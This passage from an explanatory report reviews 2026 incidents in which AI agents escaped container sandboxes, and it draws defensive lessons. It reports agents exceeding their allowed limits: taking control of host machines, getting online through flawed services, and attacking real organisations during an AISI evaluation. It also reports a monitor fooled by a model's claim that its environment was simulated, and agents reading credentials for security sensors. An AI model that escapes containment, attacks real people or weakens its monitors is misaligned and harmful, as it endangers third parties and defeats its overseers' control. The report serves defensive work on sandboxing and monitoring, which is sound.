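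*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) introduces SandboxEscapeBench, a public benchmark for container escapes with 18 published scenarios and a private set, and concludes that escape by current models is a real risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute adds that models succeed significantly more often when they may use more tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. An escape rate is therefore meaningful only alongside the model and token budget used in the test. Testing a sandbox for an hour provides little evidence that it will contain a newer model for a week. The paper's tests date from March, so its rates are even weaker evidence about the models of December.

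The causes of the year's failures differ, and a stronger wall would have helped with only some of them:

| Case | What failed | Would a stronger sandbox wall have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta models at Irregular | A misconfiguration left the internet connection open | No |
| Kimi K3 at Frontier Security | The sandbox's configuration left a way online | No |
| OpenAI's agents, May 26 and July 8 | A permitted service had flaws and could reach the internet | No |
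| OpenAI's agents, July 9 and 19 | Agents gained control of machines underneath their containers | Probably |
| Vercel Sandbox | The network filter let data through an approved server | No |
| Trail of Bits' test | The virtual machine itself had flaws | Yes, since Firecracker held |

On July 9, an OpenAI agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its container tried to connect to the internet, but a separate network control blocked it. The agent then needed the shared package server to get out. Because the network control still worked after the container's isolation had failed, this is good evidence for enforcing network rules outside the machine that holds the sandbox.

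Updates also mattered, because the flaw that agents used to get control of a host on July 19 was already public. Green writes that it was weeks old and that OpenAI had rebuilt the package server without fixing it. Maintaining a list of known flaws on every host and shared server is tedious, but it would have closed this route.

The Trail of Bits test took place under different conditions from those in which Anthropic found that standard isolation layers held while its own additions failed, so the two results need not conflict. Anthropic was writing in May about products whose agents mostly do office work and programming, and few of those agents spend hours attacking the hypervisor. Trail of Bits ordered a model with specialist skills to do that. Most of the incidents in the table also fit Anthropic's account, because the fault lay in a setting or a supporting service. It makes sense to check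 those first, because they fail more often and take little effort to test. But anyone who runs a model to measure or use its hacking skills should assume that it will attack the isolation layer too.

### See whether a warning stops the run

In July, AISI ran a hacking evaluation in which it deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools. The agents were allowed to attack only a simulated network, but some targeted real people and organisations. According to the institute's report, which Willison quotes, this happened 19 times across 122 attempts, and the attacks failed.

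AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28. OpenAI, whose model was involved in two of the cases, says that AISI stopped the evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. That is much better than OpenAI's own response in June, when its staff saw an alert and let the run continue. But the evaluation had started on July 25, so there may have been up to three days of activity before AISI responded. A builder needs to measure both how quickly a monitor detects a problem and how quickly staff respond.

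A drill can measure them. Somebody triggers a harmless violation from inside a sandbox, such as a connection to a forbidden test address, without telling the staff on duty. The result that matters is the time until the run has stopped, not the time until somebody acknowledges the alert, because a drill that ended at acknowledgment would have counted OpenAI's June response as a success.

Nobody can rely on the victim to report an intrusion. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed.

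Past incidents are useful for testing monitors. Anthropic replayed its own and found that its new monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three main incidents. A monitor that reviews the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the reasoning's conclusion that the environment was simulated. It would be harder to mislead this way if it also received evidence from outside the model, such as a network log showing a connection to a public address.

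The monitoring itself can fail during a run. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. Still, a sensor that an attacker has switched off looks the same as one that has detected nothing, so each sensor should send a regular signal to a system the agents can't reach. If a signal stops arriving, the run should be stopped.
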